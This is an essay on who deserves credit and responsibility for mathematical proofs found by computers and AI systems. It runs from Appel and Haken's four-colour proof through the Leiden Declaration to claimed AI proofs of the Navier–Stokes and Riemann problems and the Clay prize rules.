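In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to fewer than 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking these. Some mathematicians doubted that an argument nobody could check by hand was a proof, but they still credited it to Appel and Haken. John Koch, a graduate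 student who worked on the programs, was a co-author of one of the two papers, but the computer was not listed as an author of either.

Appel and Haken had devised the argument and left the checking to the machine. Twenty years later, a program found the argument too. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write *x* + *y* for "*x* or *y*" and *n*(*x*) for "not *x*". Two of the equations say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

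*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

In October 1996 EQP, a program that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and found a proof that the three equations are enough. The proof built on work by Steve Winker, who had shown that proving a simpler statement would suffice. McCune published the proof as sole author, taking responsibility for it, and stated in the paper's summary that the program had found it.

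Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has for decades listed his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, which is Hebrew for 3B1, the model number of an AT&T machine he once used. Ekhad is the sole listed author of a few papers. Zeilberger thinks computers should get credit for their contributions, but he is still the person to contact about a mistake.

### A company as the author

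In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for any fixed *c* above zero, the number stays below *n*¹⁺ᶜ once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof that one of its unreleased models had found.

The technical paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. According to the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow's co-blogger then named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

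Bubeck has a point, because many people built the model and its ability explains most of the success. One reader added that, according to the paper, an AI system even wrote the prompt. But a company name hides who chose the problem and who checked the proof, the work for which a user can most easily deserve credit. Fortnow accepts the company name and compares it with the Higgs boson paper, whose author line reads "ATLAS Collaboration". That paper also lists nearly 3,000 people at the end, and Fortnow thinks OpenAI should similarly list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes the proof.

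### The Leiden Declaration

On 2 June 2026 a working group of 16 people, most of them mathematicians, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and by the end of July more than 3,300 people had too, according to Michael Harris's Silicon Reckoner post *Mathematics is not rational, really!* Harris, who also made the remark about the train, belonged to the working group.

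The group wrote that credit and responsibility belong to humans in the mathematical community, not to automated systems. People who publish a proof have to answer for its correctness and citations, even if a machine wrote all of it. They should disclose which tools they used and try to find the sources behind a model's ideas. If they can't find them, they should say so in the paper.

The group argues for crediting only humans because AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor" behind a result. This is true as a claim about causes, since no model could have learned mathematics without the work of mathematicians. But the group also values a system in which "specific authors" take credit for their discoveries, and pointing to collective labour doesn't identify those authors. If a model generates a proof from a prompt that another model wrote, the Declaration rules out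 crediting the models but gives little help in choosing among the builders, the users and the people who wrote the training data.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a polynomial function has a polynomial inverse. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) took an extreme form of the tool view, insisting that Claude had not solved the conjecture and was "just like a piece of chalk". A mathematician using chalk chooses every symbol, so the comparison is fair only if Alpöge chose the polynomials in the counterexample himself.

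### OpenAI declines to name human authors

When OpenAI announced its ten results at the beginning of August, it declined to claim human authorship of the proofs but took responsibility for their correctness. It wrote that claiming human authorship would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". It estimated that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public prices of one of its models.

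Harris complained in Silicon Reckoner that OpenAI had expressed deep respect for the Declaration's signers and contradicted them in the next sentence. A reader replied that one can respect people and still disagree with them, which seems right. Harris also ran OpenAI's statement through an AI-text detector, which flagged the sentence about authorship as machine-written, though he has no opinion on how reliable the detector is. Even if it was right, OpenAI is still responsible for the statement, just as a minister is responsible for a speech that someone else wrote.

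Harris's more practical objection is that OpenAI's position conflicts with publishers' rules. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science research, requires every author to meet three conditions. We can apply them to the ten proofs:

| ACM condition | The model | OpenAI as a company | The staff involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an identifiable human being | No | No | Yes |
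| Made a substantial intellectual contribution | Yes | Yes, by building the model | Unclear |
| Takes full responsibility for the content | No | Yes, for correctness | If they agree to |

The ACM doesn't currently allow collective authorship either, so a paper with "OpenAI" as its only author would break the rules. Harris concludes that the company would have to name human authors to publish any of the ten proofs in an ACM journal. But the ACM also forbids gift authorship, which means listing people who didn't contribute enough. OpenAI would therefore have to show that the employees it named had contributed substantially through work such as choosing the problems and preparing the manuscripts. If that work doesn't count as a substantial contribution, the papers have no eligible author under the ACM's rules.

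Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which says that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. These are good reasons to think that a model can't carry out an author's duties, but it may still have found the proof.

One of Harris's readers proposed letting people list a model as a co-author while they alone take responsibility for the whole paper. This would record the model's contribution, but a sentence like McCune's does that and can also explain what the machine did.

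Anthropic also gave its model credit that month. An unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic called the write-up "Claude's paper" and said two of its mathematicians had validated it.

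### Should a machine be allowed to be an author?

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers hadn't signed the Declaration by the end of July, although he thinks it makes "an important and positive contribution". Harris quotes his objection to the passage on human authorship. Gowers imagines an AI system that reads the literature, finds problems and solves many of them without help. It also writes its solutions in a form that a computer can check line by line, so nobody seriously doubts that they are correct. In that case, he writes, "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for".

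Thomas Hales, known for his computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, told Harris that he hadn't signed either, for the same reason. Both men gave the unit-distance result as an example of a theorem whose legitimate author is an AI system.

Harris replies that logic can't settle the question, because authorship is a social convention and decisions about it are political. He describes how particle physicists had to invent rules for experiments with hundreds of members. In 1988 the team behind a detector at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors of every physics paper and that the engineers should be authors of the first one. A 1994 policy for a detector at Fermilab required authors to spend 12 hours a week on work related to the experiments.

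Harris is right that people can choose whose names go on a paper. But the Stanford team's rule didn't change how much the engineers had done for the second paper. Similarly, if a journal allows only human authors, that doesn't show that a human had the idea for a proof.

Harris also thinks an author has to intend to be one. He says that if a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. This is true, but the obvious explanation is that the blocks produced the proof by luck. A model that regularly produces valid proofs isn't just lucky, whether or not it has intentions.

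His other example is the gas leak at Bhopal. Courts spent decades working out who was responsible, and nobody suggested blaming the tank. This is a good argument against holding machines liable, but it has less to do with credit, because the tank hadn't shown any ability that someone might have wanted to praise.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. One is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof as the product of an internal system. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), credits AI, while the summary below it credits "Mathematicians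 at OpenAI".

According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set its model to work on all six Millennium Prize problems that were still open. As many as 10,000 agents ran at once, exchanging 2.7 million messages in about 88 hours. Although the company was trying to solve the problems, its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

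Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had begun only after hearing about their work. OpenAI confirmed that rumours of solutions had inspired its attempt but said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair released it. It acknowledged that they were first on a related problem, the Euler equations.

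Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result but ruled out Alpöge as a co-author because he works for a competitor. This offer is hard to reconcile with the August statement. If naming a human author would misrepresent a machine-generated proof, then naming Buckmaster would have misrepresented this one, unless his job was only to explain it. And if the pair's earlier work had earned them authorship, Alpöge deserved it regardless of his employer.

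OpenAI also said it would not claim the $1 million prize. That is consistent with declining human authorship, but the company still publicly announced that its system had solved the problem. For a company that sells AI models, that publicity may be worth more than the prize.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Instead of a paper, he posted a four-page note and a proof in Lean, a computer language in which a machine can check every step (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

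The hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Let Λ(*n*) be ln *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, and let *ψ*(*X*) be the sum of Λ(*n*) for all *n* up to *X*. This is a weighted count of primes and their powers, and it is roughly equal to *X*. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for some constant *C* and every *X* from 2 upwards,

|*ψ*(*X*) − *X*| ≤ *C*√*X* (ln *X*)²

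Mathematicians had long known how to prove a similar statement about function fields, in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's proof from around 1970 uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* can't have more than *d* zeros, even if we count repeated zeros repeatedly. If it has a zero of multiplicity *m* at each of *N* points, then *mN* ≤ *d*, and so

*N* ≤ *d*/*m*

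For example, (*x* − 1)³(*x* − 2)³ has degree 6 and two zeros of multiplicity 3. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero of high multiplicity at every point he wanted to count, which showed there couldn't be too many. To find the multiplicity of a zero, one differentiates the polynomial, and nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with OpenAI publishing an argument that Alpöge recognised as a version of Stepanov's without the multiplicity. Alpöge combined two different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. By his account, Claude then "far outpaced" him.

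Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. They were considering theta lifts, a way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain would have the same effect as one extra unit of multiplicity, and Claude suggested that for a sum up to *X* the chain should contain √*X* lifts. For *X* = 1,000,000, that is 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this to make his fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

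He released a complete argument before he fully understood it. He says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof relies on, and that where Claude was the expert, he was partly paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense.

Almost everything known about this division of labour comes from Alpöge. He works for the company that sells Claude, which is a reason to be careful about his praise, but he also gave Claude credit that he could have kept for himself. He wrote the note within days of finishing, though people can forget within a week which ideas came from a chatbot. Claude prepared the timeline by searching the records. The full conversations would be better evidence than the note or the timeline.

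On this account, Alpöge chose the problem, saw that OpenAI's argument would be useful and found the direction, while Claude made at least one choice that he considers astonishing and that determined how the proof works. If so, neither the chalk comparison nor "Claude did it" is right. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writes that Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude's assistance, but also calls the proof the moment people realised that AI had overtaken them in mathematics. Given what Alpöge says about the end of the work, "assistance" seems to give Claude too little credit.

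### What the Lean proof settles

The original Lean proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a computer check all of it, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Every file passed, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, which other programmers had written independently, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and statements that the theorems need.

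On 25 November, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checkers accepted it.

These checks show that the proof is correct but not why it works. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen steps that the Lean proof covers.

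### Who could win the Clay prize?

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and looked forward to a struggle to establish "rigorous human understanding" of the proof. It named Alpöge as the person who announced the proof but did not say who found it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, normally requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Files on a website don't meet the first condition. Even if a journal published the proof this month, the institute couldn't award the prize before December 2028.

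The rules on assigning credit leave the institute a lot of freedom:

- It can give the prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or give it to nobody.
- It has to consider whether the solution "depends crucially" on insights that someone had already published. It can mention that work in the citation or include its author in the award.
- If it can't decide who deserves the credit, it can withhold the prize. It can reconsider if new information appears, but only after another two years.

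Only a "person" is eligible. Lawyers sometimes use this word to include companies, but it is hard to see how it could include Claude.

The rule about earlier work could matter for both proofs. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, reasoning that their research programme had led to the solution and the institute couldn't reward an AI system. For the Riemann hypothesis, the earlier work includes a model's argument that OpenAI published in October. If the institute thinks that argument was crucial, it can say so in the citation, but there may be no human author to include in the award.

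Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa may well deserve a share of the prize for ideas the solution uses, but not all of it just because a machine can't win it. The only Clay prize awarded so far went to Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He turned it down, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had used, deserved as much credit.

Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that "we haven't decided" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). He thinks the credit matters more than the money because mathematicians care about beauty and fair recognition for their work, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (凤凰网, 2026). Alpöge hasn't said whether he will claim the prize.

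### Credit without responsibility

Fortnow describes a small version of the same problem. Suppose you write a paper with a student by email, and each of you does half the work. You then discover that the student was mostly pasting your emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. Fortnow thinks the student should be removed as an author, but finds it strange to call you the sole author.

A person who checks a paper carefully can take responsibility for all of it, even if half the ideas were not theirs. Journals can therefore require a human to take responsibility, as COPE and the ACM do, without crediting that person with everything admirable in the paper. The Declaration makes this distinction harder to express because it gives both credit and responsibility to humans.

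OpenAI's August statement separates the two more honestly, but taking responsibility for correctness is easy when a computer has checked every line. Someone still has to make sure that the theorem in Lean is the one people care about, which is why Rubinstein explains how the five Lean statements correspond to the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. Someone also has to find the earlier work that the proof uses, which some mathematicians complained OpenAI had failed to do in August. People also need to explain the argument and answer questions about it.

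Gowers's autonomous system would do much of the first job, but not necessarily the others. If it also cited its sources and explained its proofs well, he would be right that a human would have little left to be responsible for.

The work of explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has barely begun, and the institute has made an explanation a condition of the prize, though its written rules require general acceptance but not understanding. The rules allow it to reward people whose ideas came before a solution, but don't explicitly allow it to reward people who later explain one. After Perelman posted his proof, several teams of mathematicians spent years writing out the details, and the institute offered the prize to him alone. Perelman could explain his own argument, but whoever makes the Riemann proof understandable may have to discover ideas in it that Alpöge never had. The rules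 don't specify whether that would count as solving the problem.
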